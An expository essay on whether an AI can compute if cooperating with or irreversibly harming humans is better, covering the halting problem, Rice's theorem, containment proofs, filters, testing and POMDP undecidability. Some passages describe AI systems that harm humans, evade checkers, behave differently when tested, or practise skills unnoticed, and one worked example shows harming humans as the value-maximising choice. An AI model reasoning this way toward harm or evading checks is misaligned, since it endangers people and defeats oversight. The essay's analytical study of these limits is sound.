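# Whether Long-Run Outcomes Can Be Computed, and How Bounded Agents Decide Without Certainty

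## The argument and the terms it uses

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer at all. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory those answers require. Philosophers and computer scientists have used theorems from both fields to argue about artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular about what a very powerful AI system could know about the results of its own actions.

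Imagine such a system with two options. It can *cooperate*, which here means working with humans, or it can *harm*, which means harming them irreversibly for its own ends. Suppose also that it cares how things turn out over a very long time. There is an argument that it could never find out which option to take:

1. The right choice between cooperating and harming depends on the long-run outcomes of each.
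2. Which of the two has the better long-run outcome is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gets the answer right in every case, or else working it out takes more computation than the system has.
3. An agent that cannot settle which option is better cannot choose between them, or at any rate has no justified choice.

The argument has no canonical statement, and this version combines ideas from several authors, most of whom had other aims. For premise 1, it draws on Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), who remark in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that fully comparing two actions means taking all their consequences into account, which they think no agent can do in general. The premise applies only to a system with long-term goals. A system whose goals covered only the next hour, or that followed a fixed rule against harming people, would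 not need the calculation.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a passage that states Premise 2, that computing what an action implies can become intractable when there are too many agents or the time horizon is too long. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that even a simple environment, one with a short description, can take extensive computation to predict.

The closest claim to premise 3 is in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024), which holds that a moral agent must reach decisions in all circumstances and within the time available. Premise 3 combines two claims of different strength. The first is that the agent *cannot choose*. This is a claim about behaviour, and it is false of even very simple machines, since a program can toss a coin or take the first option on its list. The second is that the agent has *no justified choice*, which a coin toss does not refute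 because the claim is about reasons.

### Four conclusions

People who accept something like these premises go on to quite different conclusions:

- The system would hold back from harming humans.
- It would be paralysed.
- We cannot know what it will do.
- Calculations of expected value, the average of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, lose their authority.

These do not sit well together. If the system reliably holds back, for instance, then we do know something about what it will do.

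*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. It argues that the superintelligence will one day know far more than it does now, and that sparing humans keeps open an option that may prove valuable, since bringing humanity back after destroying it would probably take a lot of resources. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) revises the letter and extends the plea to the rest of life on Earth. One commenter on the original, writing as an AI with a worthless goal and no interest in people, replied that it would keep humans around while it was unsure, because doing so takes few resources, but "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". The commenter has a point, because an open option is worth something to an agent that expects to learn more. If the question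 could not be computed, the AI would remain uncertain, but waiting would not give it an answer either.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes restraining AI systems through ignorance that greater intelligence would not remove. The systems would be given a constructed worldview in which our universe is a simulation, run to obtain training data from human lives. The operator tolerates some harm to humans, but past a certain point will act against the AI or end the run. No agent inside the simulation can tell where that point is, so the AI does no harm at all. Greater intelligence would not help, because in this worldview the results of the operator's training run do not exist yet. The AI has reason to be cautious because harming humans may end the world, while cooperating will not. Ignorance that applied equally to both options would not favor caution.

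Another argument for restraint does not depend on computability. The research group AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run the power grid and make its chips, which last about five to seven years. It would have to rely on skills it had never tested. The problem is a lack of evidence rather than a limit on computation, and the AI could solve it by practising, although humans might notice.

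The idea of an agent paralysed by reasoning about consequences has a longer history. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett tells of a robot whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come with it. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans, and the bomb goes off just as it finishes proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, taught to ignore irrelevant implications, is still outside the room listing thousands of them when the bomb goes off. Philosophers call this the frame problem. One form of it, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, is whether it is possible in principle to limit the reasoning needed to work out an action's consequences. Dennett argues that some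 way of thinking quickly enough exists, because people make themselves midnight snacks without proving theorems about the refrigerator. For him the puzzle is how it works, and he does not take the story to show that machines cannot act.

A machine that never reaches a decision can still do harm. Passamonti imagines a military drone on course to strike an air base when civilians gather beside the target. The drone must work out whether to abort, and if the calculation never ends, it carries out the strike already under way. Whether paralysis protects anybody therefore depends on what the machine does by default. Passamonti rests the case on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, but infers too much from the theorem. The theorem implies that no machine can tell, for every possible agent, whether that agent will reach a decision, but this does not mean that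 any particular drone will fail to reach one. A designer can also always fit a timer that aborts the strike.

Some writers cite theorems to support the claim that we cannot know what an AI system will do. A text at Mind Matters (2019), a website on natural and artificial intelligence, lists unpredictability among the impossibility results of AI safety and draws on Rice's theorem, a general result about what no algorithm can determine about programs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) uses related results to argue against the hope of verifying that a system is safe. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, responds by comparing such a system with the chess program Stockfish. We cannot foresee Stockfish's moves against us, but we can easily foresee that it will win. We may therefore be able to predict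 the outcome of a system's actions without predicting the actions themselves, though that outcome could still be bad for us.

The conclusion about expected value is meant to apply to human reasoners as much as to machines. Critics of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, have argued that its recommendations rest on calculations nobody can carry out.

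### The observer's question and the system's question

This literature addresses two questions that are easy to confuse. An observer wants to know whether the system will harm humans, while the system has to determine which option serves its own ends.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) considers the problem from an outside observer's perspective. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. Because the proof is about a checker that must handle every possible program, it doesn't show whether a particular system is uncertain when choosing between its own two options.

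Predicting what a program will do and working out which option is better are different problems, and either can be easy where the other is hopeless. A program whose only instruction is to harm humans has no decision to make, even though no checker can classify all programs correctly. Another program might spend an hour on an intractable question about the far future and then cooperate regardless of the result. Anyone who reads its code can tell that it will cooperate, but the program never determines which option was better.

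Premise 2 is about the question the system faces, so a theorem that supports it must start from different inputs: a description of the world, a set of goals and the available options. Results about checking programs for harm support the claim that we cannot know what the system will do. They do not directly support conclusions about restraint or paralysis, which depend on the system's own doubt.

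### Questions that no algorithm can answer

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out step by step, such as the method for long division. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about each input in a set, such as "Is this number prime?" for every whole number. Alfonseca and colleagues give the standard definition, under which a problem is decidable if some algorithm finishes and returns the correct answer on every input. Otherwise, the problem is undecidable.

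The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. The proof that no algorithm solves it is short, and Englert and colleagues present it roughly as follows.

Suppose there were an algorithm H that always answered correctly. A program is only text, so we can hand a program to another program as input, or even to itself. Use H to build a new program D, which takes any program B as its input and does this:

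- It runs H to find out whether B stops when given its own text.
- If H outputs "yes", D goes into an endless loop.
- If H outputs "no", D stops.

We now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have output "no", which is wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have output "yes", which is also wrong. So no algorithm can do what we supposed H to do.

The proof does not prevent us from telling whether many individual programs stop. A program without loops or backward jumps always stops, and anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. Programs that never stop are harder, because a million steps without a result do not show whether the next step will produce one.

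Englert and colleagues apply the theorem to a case in which a machine has to act. An engineer who may be untrustworthy delivers software to control a railway switch. The software may contain a hidden instruction that, on some input, will send a train into a group of workers. A robot guard must release the engineer if the software is sound and keep her in custody if it is malicious. One choice is clearly right, the robot has the complete source code, and chance plays no part, but no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might deliver.

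This holds even if she promises, truthfully, that her software always finishes quickly. For any program B and input y, she could write software that reads a signal of length n, simulates the first n steps of B on y, and reaches the hidden instruction only if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, and some signal triggers the instruction if and only if B stops on y. A robot that could always tell whether such software is dangerous could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In some cases the robot must either choose wrongly or calculate forever, and while it calculates, an innocent engineer may stay locked up.

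That result is closer to premise 2 than a theorem about outside observers, because the agent making the choice now faces the undecidable question. It still falls short of the premise because the right act depends on someone else's program, and because the paper stipulates a moral standard for "right", while the argument needs a standard based on the system's own ends.

### Questions that cost too much

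A decidable problem may still take too much time or memory to solve in practice. Complexity theorists classify problems by how these requirements grow with the size of the input. They usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as the square or the cube.

P is the class of decision problems that have an efficient algorithm. One example is deciding whether a basket of shopping costs less than fifty pounds, because doubling the number of items about doubles the amount of adding.

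NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, given the right evidence. Suppose you are packing a bag with a weight limit and want to know whether you can fit in items worth at least £1,000 in total. If someone gives you a selection, you can check it quickly by adding up the weights and values. Finding one yourself may take much longer, because each extra item doubles the number of possible selections, and thirty items allow more than a billion.

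A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. The usual example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion different tours. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but no known algorithm is efficient on every map. The bag and the round trip are both examples in Pebblebed's essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, which argues that such problems limit an AI just as they limit us, however clever it is. If P and NP are different, as nearly all specialists believe, this is true of exact solutions that must work on every input.

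PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a word game where players take turns naming places from an agreed list. Each place must begin with the last letter of the previous one, no place can be repeated, and the first player who is stuck loses. A computer can solve this by exploring every line of play in turn and storing only the current one, though this may take an enormous amount of time. A winning strategy has to cover every possible reply, so there may be no short piece of evidence for a friend to hand over, as there was with the bag. PSPACE contains all of NP, because a computer can try each possible piece of evidence in turn and reuse the same memory.

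### Worst cases and single cases

Most of these hardness results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size. Other inputs can be easy, such as a thousand items that all fit in the bag. To apply such a result to a real decision, one has to show that the decision resembles the hard inputs.

The gap is wider for undecidability, because a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense. If one option really is better, then either a one-line program that prints "cooperate" or one that prints "harm" gives the right answer. We may not know which program that is, but our not knowing doesn't prove that no algorithm can give the answer. Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions, while premise 2 as stated is about one choice. Someone who defends the premise has to say which family the choice belongs to, and why the methods that work on many questions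 in that family fail on this one.

Englert and colleagues warn that whether *most* cases of the halting problem are hard is a surprisingly subtle question, because there are infinitely many cases and what counts as "most" depends on how one encodes programs as text. They allow that the bad cases for their robot may be rare and contrived.

### Expected value and bounded agents

None of the definitions so far mention probability, and an agent that is unsure of the future will normally want to use it. The expected value of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

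EV(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × value(outcome)

Suppose cooperating has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 to the system, harming has a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 150, and each otherwise yields nothing. The expected values are 90 and 75, so a system that maximises expected value cooperates. With other numbers, it could choose to harm. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes, maximising an expectation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so knowing that an agent chooses this way isn't enough to know which outcomes it prefers.

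The system in this example chooses without knowing which option will turn out better. It still needs the probabilities, which may take a lot of computation to work out. The theory of ideal agents often ignores this computation. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent described in *From Grind to Grasp*, considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. It does not take into account how much computation this requires.

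A bounded agent, by contrast, has limited time, memory and computation, as does every person and every machine that anyone will build. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who argued that such agents satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough rather than search all possible futures for the best one. The paper also suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decision is reasonable given what it knows and what it can do. By that standard, a system could be justified in cooperating, or in harming, without having determined which was better in the long run. This contradicts Premise 3, so anyone who wants to keep the premise has to explain why an agent should need to know which is better when no agent could find out.

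## Whether any program can tell if another will harm humans

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it will harm humans, even when the test has the program's code. They first circulated the proof in 2016 and published it in 2021. Other researchers have since disputed how much it implies about the systems people build.

### A program that harms only if another one stops

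Suppose that such a test exists, and call it Harm. It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and outputs "yes" if running R on D would harm humans and "no" if it would not. The proof uses Harm to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody, because T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if that ever finishes, carries out HarmHumans, an instruction that harms people within a finite time.
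3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm harms humans. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction.
4. Give HaltHarm to Harm, with T and I as the input. The output is "yes" exactly when T stops on I.

Harm would therefore tell us, for every program and input, whether the program stops. No algorithm can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof assumes only that some action a program can set off counts as harm and that pure calculation does not, so it does not require a theory of harm. The same steps would show that no program can tell whether another will ever switch off a lamp. A more intelligent checker would not help. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that an intelligent machine is a physical device, and that as far as we know an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can calculate anything that a physical process can. A superintelligence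 might be much faster, but it could not solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that a perfect containment program would need a correct version of Harm, because it would have to run R on D when that is harmless and block it otherwise. To connect this with superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, may include anything a program could take as input. HaltHarm is one fixed program and only its input varies, so the result can apply to a single machine, provided that the machine will run whatever program appears in its input.

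### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953. A semantic property of a program depends only on whether the program gives an output for each input and what that output is. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that for every non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

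The proof works like the one about harm. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.) Some other program, Q, has it. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that takes an input y, runs T on I, ignores the result and then runs Q on y. If T stops on I, the new program behaves exactly like Q, so it has the property. If T runs forever on I, the new program also runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

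The theorem covers questions that sound much simpler than the one about harm, such as whether a program accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs stop on the same inputs. It does not cover the length of a program, which is a fact about the code that anyone can check by counting.

### Properties that depend on speed

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox objects that intelligence is probably not a semantic property. A version of ChatGPT that took a year over each reply would give the same outputs as the real one, but we would hesitate to call it equally intelligent. Fox conjectures that a machine has to work within some time limit to count as intelligent or moral. A driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren may have one second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and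 hitting a car. We would not call a machine moral if it nearly always took too long to decide in such cases, even if its eventual answers were good.

A property with a time limit is never semantic, because slowing a program down can make it break the limit without changing its outputs. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether we could test for intelligence or morality. Fox agrees with Alfonseca and colleagues that harm is semantic, and hence undecidable, if we define it by a machine's outputs.

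But a time limit does not make a property decidable. The railway software in Englert, Siebert and Ziegler's example always finishes quickly, and it is harmless on every signal if and only if another program, B, never stops. So no algorithm can decide which programs are both fast and harmless. Nor can an algorithm decide which programs are "moral" under any definition that accepts this software when it is harmless and rejects it when it is not. Fox's argument shows that Rice's theorem does not apply to such properties, but many of them are still undecidable.

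### All programs and particular programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published in February 2021 by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but rejects the claim, made in many popular accounts, that the proof shows nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but an engineer needs a proof about only one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

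CSER's example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who reads the code can prove that it never harms humans.

Other short programs are much harder to judge. One example goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two prime numbers, and carries out HarmHumans if it finds one that is not. This program harms humans if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Proving the program harmless is therefore equivalent to proving the conjecture, which dates from 1742 and has gone unproven for more than 250 years. We don't know whether the program is harmful because of a gap in mathematics that someone may fill, and that gap does not make the question undecidable.

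In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about forty Turing machines, which are very simple idealised computers, with only five internal states each. Researchers believed these machines would never stop but could not prove it. A group of volunteers called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every case in 2024. CSER remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. But programs can be very hard to predict without any such effort, since researchers found these machines by going through all the small machines in turn. Still, few programs that engineers write for a purpose are this hard to predict.

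The main disagreement is over the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not, and that it would have little reason to run them. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people calculate for reasons, and we do not call them unpredictable in principle.

CSER is right that being able to run every program is different from doing so. It is less clear that developers will build systems with proofs in mind. They now let AI agents write and run their own code, and they train the underlying models instead of writing them line by line. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that we would be "toast" if we had to control a highly intelligent machine that somebody handed to us, but that fortunately we get to design it. Fox adds that we may be losing this advantage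 because today's models are so opaque.

### Checkers that may refuse to answer

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people make progress on undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers. They write that a test for harm would, at best, have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

Perfect containment is impossible only if we insist on running every harmless program. A checker that runs a program only if it finds a correct proof that the program is harmless will never let a harmful one through. The theorem implies that every such checker will also block some harmless programs, perhaps including the one that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture, but it does not imply that the programs allowed to run must be useless. How much we would lose by blocking some harmless programs depends on which programs we can find proofs for, and computability theory does not determine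 that.

### Machines that have to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build only systems that always stop, and assemble them from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations and then gives its output. If its input is always L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and see whether each output is acceptable.

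Requiring a program to stop does not by itself make its harmlessness decidable. The railway software always stops, but whether it is harmless is still undecidable because its signals can have any length. The networks differ because their inputs also have a fixed length, though Melo and colleagues accept that trying every input is intractable. An input of 1,000 bits, about 125 letters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible values, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

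They therefore suggest a filter, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output before its release and substitutes an approved default if the output is unacceptable. This takes one check per output and works for any model that always stops. They say the hard part is defining the judge. If "acceptable" means that an output causes no harm in the world, the judge has to work out the consequences of releasing it, which may be as hard as the original problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* raises another difficulty with filters, citing a 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

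The halting problem returns when a language model runs as an agent. The model may stop after every reply, but letting it act, look at the result and act again creates a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, and also describe a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any possible reward. The counter is safer because it stops the system whatever its goals are, while the penalty only gives it a reason to stop. Neither prevents harm before the system stops, and Melo and colleagues note that halting makes it possible to check a system but does not make it safe.

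### Finite machines

The halting problem is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite. A machine with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states. If it gets no new input and runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will cycle through the same states forever. A checker can therefore simulate the machine and count its steps. If the machine is still running when the count passes 2^M, it will never halt. This check takes little more than twice the machine's memory, but it could take longer than the age of the universe even for a machine with 1,000 bits.

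The theorems about harm and semantic properties concern idealised machines with unlimited memory. They do not show that it is impossible to compute whether a program running on a real computer with a fixed input will harm humans.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that alignment remains unverifiable even when machines are finite. It relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "every" and "some". The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence in this language, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them.

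The proof represents a program's run as a grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell. For any program, one can write a sentence that is true of a grid exactly when the grid records a complete run ending with the program stopping. Such a finite grid exists if and only if the program stops, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when the program never stops. An algorithm that could always recognise such truths would solve the halting problem.

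Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that exhaustive search can determine whether any single configuration is safe, though in the worst case this problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

This result does not apply to machines that anyone could build, because the theorem is about finite structures of every size. If we limit the size, even to the number of atoms in the observable universe, there are only finitely many configurations, and an algorithm could in principle check them all. The theorem is also about an algorithm that has to handle every sentence. A designer may need to prove only one safety requirement, and some requirements have short proofs that hold for hardware of any size.

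Gumbau Mezquita wants a certificate that covers every configuration because an advanced system may rewrite itself into something new. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to this case too. Under certain conditions on how a system changes itself, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next change will turn it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

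That last step is a mistake, as a small example shows. Suppose an update rule adds one to every number a program outputs, and a program is safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 13. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. A program that always outputs 12 is safe now but becomes unsafe at the next update. A program that always outputs 20 will change to 21, then 22, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it will always be safe, so here again a result about all programs does not rule out a proof about a particular program.

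### Large networks and finite tests

Results about how much computation checking requires are more relevant to real systems. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program, and NP-hard for feedforward networks, which pass data once through a fixed series of layers. The feedforward networks engineers build are finite, so the obstacle to checking them is the amount of computation. Because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, some of these networks may be easy to check.

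*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a position paper, draws on Agarwal and on similar results, including one about a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In the worst case, verifying even simple properties of such a network takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper claims less than Gumbau Mezquita does. It says that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify, but that we should not expect a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use. The theorems support this claim, which applies to finite machines as well as idealised ones.

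Developers mostly rely on testing, and one of Gumbau Mezquita's simpler arguments about testing does apply to real machines. For any finite set of test inputs, some possible system behaves perfectly on all of them and badly on others. This is true even of finite machines, as long as they have more possible inputs than we test. The argument applies only to checkers that look at nothing but outputs, not to those that read the code and look for a proof.

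Testing can still show that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on more than 1 per cent of the inputs it meets in use. If we test it on 459 inputs drawn at random from the same source, the chance of seeing at least one failure is over 99 per cent. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, "under general conditions", any impossibility result about perfect safety also holds when we tolerate a small rate of error. That cannot be true for every kind of error, because random testing can detect a failure rate above a chosen level.

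Random testing fails if an attacker picks the inputs, or if the system can recognise a test and behave differently. Even a system that fails only once in a million uses will fail about a hundred times if people use it a hundred million times, and a single failure may be too many if the harm is irreversible.

### When the system is its own observer

Melo and colleagues describe a model that would defeat any checker. The model runs the checker on its own code, then gives a bad output if the verdict is "aligned" and good outputs if it is "misaligned".

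A system that tries to forecast its own choice can run into the same problem. If its code makes it do the opposite of whatever it forecasts, whether that is cooperating or causing harm, then no forecast it completes before choosing can be correct. This also holds for machines with finite memory, because the argument requires only that the system finish its forecast and then do the opposite. If the code instead made the system do whatever it had forecast, either forecast would come true, so forecasting would not help it decide.

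To choose between cooperating with humans and harming them, a system has to compare what would happen in each case, but it does not have to predict its own choice first. Theorems about checking arbitrary programs do not show that it cannot make this comparison.

The method of proof does carry over to the system's own choice between cooperating with humans and harming them. HaltHarm makes harm depend on whether T stops, and we can make the value of cooperating depend on it too. Suppose that humans are running T and will give the system something it values highly if T ever finishes, provided it has cooperated with them. If T never finishes, the system would do better by harming them. An algorithm that picked the better option for every possible T would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. This result requires an offer with no time limit. If the offer expired after a million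 steps, the system could run T for that many steps and see whether it finished.

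## Whether the better option over an unlimited future can be computed

The bargain over program T shows that a system's own choice can require solving the halting problem, but only because the deal includes an arbitrary program. Theorems about planning establish a similar result without such a program, assuming only a few possible situations, some randomness, and an unlimited future. How much these theorems matter depends on how much weight the system gives the distant future and whether it needs an exact answer.

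### A world seen only in part

The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build it from these parts:

- a finite set of states that the world can be in, including a starting state
- a finite set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action
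- a finite set of observations, and a rule for which one the agent makes in each state
- a reward for taking each action in each state

The agent sees the observations but not the states. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on all the observations so far. Rewards over an endless future might add up to infinity, so the model usually multiplies a reward that arrives n steps from now by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of an option is the expected total of these discounted rewards if the agent takes the option and then follows the best policy.

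Suppose humans are either reliable partners or unreliable ones, with equal probability, and never change. Each step of cooperation gives the system a reward of 1 if they are reliable and 0 if they are not. Harming them is irreversible and gives a reward of 0.6 on that step and every later one. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Harming at once is then worth 6. If the system can never find out which sort of humans it faces, cooperating forever is worth only 5, and cooperating for a while before harming is worth something in between, so harming immediately is best. Cooperating first is better if a single step of cooperation reveals which sort they are. Half the time, the system goes on cooperating and earns 10. The other half, it earns nothing on the first step and then harms them, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Cooperating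 first is therefore worth 7.7 on average.

The undecidability theorems are about whether one method can work for every POMDP. They don't rule out solving a particular one, as we just did in this example.

### A tile puzzle inside a planning problem

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved the main results in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999), and published a fuller version in 2003. No algorithm can determine, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Nor can any algorithm determine, for every POMDP with an unlimited future, whether some policy has more than a given value. This is true whether the agent discounts its rewards, adds them up or averages them over time.

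Their proof adapts an older theorem about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of letters, moving at random from state to state with probabilities that depend on the letter. As Fijalkow (2017) explains in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, this is a POMDP in which the agent observes nothing. The letters are its actions, and its policy is a string that it picks in advance, hoping to end in an "accepting" state. Fijalkow sketches a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether some string reaches a given chance of success:

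1. Start with a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. You have a few kinds of tile, each with one string of binary digits on the top and another on the bottom. Can you lay tiles in a row, using each kind as often as you like, so that the top and bottom rows read the same? With the tiles 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, you can: first, third, second, third gives 101110011 in both rows. No algorithm can tell, for every set of tiles, whether there is a solution.
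2. A three-state automaton can turn digits into a probability. At each digit it tosses a coin. On heads it waits for the next digit. On tails it moves for good to "accept" if the digit is 1 and to "reject" if it is 0. After 101, its chance of having accepted is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, which is the binary fraction 0.101.
3. Now build an automaton whose letters are tiles. It tosses a coin at the start. On heads it reads the top row, which makes it accept with some probability t. On tails it reads the bottom row, whose binary fraction is b, and swaps "accept" with "reject". Its overall chance of accepting is t/2 + (1 − b)/2, which is exactly 1/2 when the rows match and at no other time, apart from a technicality about final zeros.
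4. Run two independent copies on the same tiles, and define success as the first accepting and the second rejecting. If each accepts with probability p, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 only when p is 1/2. Some plan therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/4 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

Asking for more than a given probability, instead of at least that much, is also undecidable.

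Such a problem can be undecidable even when the world has only 11 states. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) proves this for one fixed automaton, where the only input is the probability of starting in each state. An agent could know every law of this world and still have no algorithm that answers the question for every set of beliefs about where it starts.

These results depend on partial observation. When an agent can see the true state at every step, efficient algorithms find the best policy even over an unlimited discounted future, as Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*.

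The difficulty remains when future rewards are discounted. Suppose the agent can stop the automaton at any time, and receives a reward of 1 if the automaton is then in an accepting state and −1 if not. With discount factor γ, stopping after a string of n letters that leads to acceptance with probability p is worth γⁿ(2p − 1), and never stopping is worth 0. The best value is therefore above 0 if and only if some string gives a better than even chance of acceptance, and no algorithm can always determine whether such a string exists.

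### From reaching a value to comparing two options

Madani and colleagues' theorem addresses whether a value can be reached, but the system has to determine which of two options is better. In 2026, a critic of longtermism connected the two questions with a short construction.

Any POMDP and target value r can be turned into a choice between two options at a new starting point. "Enter" leads into the POMDP one step later. "Safe" leads to a state that never changes and gives a reward of r(1 − γ) on every step. If γ is 0.99 and r is 50, for example, the reward is 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 50. Rewards begin after one step under both options, so "enter" has a value of γ times the best value in the POMDP, and "safe" has a value of γr. Entering is therefore better exactly when the POMDP can yield more than r. No algorithm can always determine whether a POMDP can do so, so no algorithm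 can always determine which of two options is better.

The construction works with discounting, but the critic also wants it to cover agents that weight all future rewards equally. When γ = 1, the safe option gives a reward of r(1 − 1) = 0 on every step, so its total value is 0 and comparing the other option with it no longer tests against the target r. To fix this, the safe option can instead give r once and nothing afterwards. For an agent that cares about its average reward, the safe option should give r on every step.

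With that correction, the theorem supports a version of premise 2, that the better option is undecidable or would take too much computation to work out. The agent compares its own two options by its own standard, unlike the robot guarding the railway. But the result does not favour cooperation, because either harming humans or cooperating could be the option with a fixed and known future, while the other leads into the POMDP.

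The critic concludes that longtermists may use expected value as a private rule of thumb, but cannot claim that mathematics shows one intervention to be better than another. One reply is that a good estimate would be enough. The critic answers with theorems showing that good estimates can be too slow to compute for agents without memory, and impossible for agents that care about average reward. These theorems don't cover agents that have a memory and discount the future, for whom an algorithm can compute estimates to any desired accuracy.

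### Cutting off a discounted future

Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Everything after the first N steps can add at most 0.99ᴺ/(1 − 0.99), or 100 × 0.99ᴺ, to the total. This is below 0.01 when N is at least 917. A system can therefore ignore everything after step 917 and still estimate each option's total to within 0.01, where the highest possible total is 100. If it picks the option with the highest total over those 917 steps, it loses at most 0.01 compared with the best choice.

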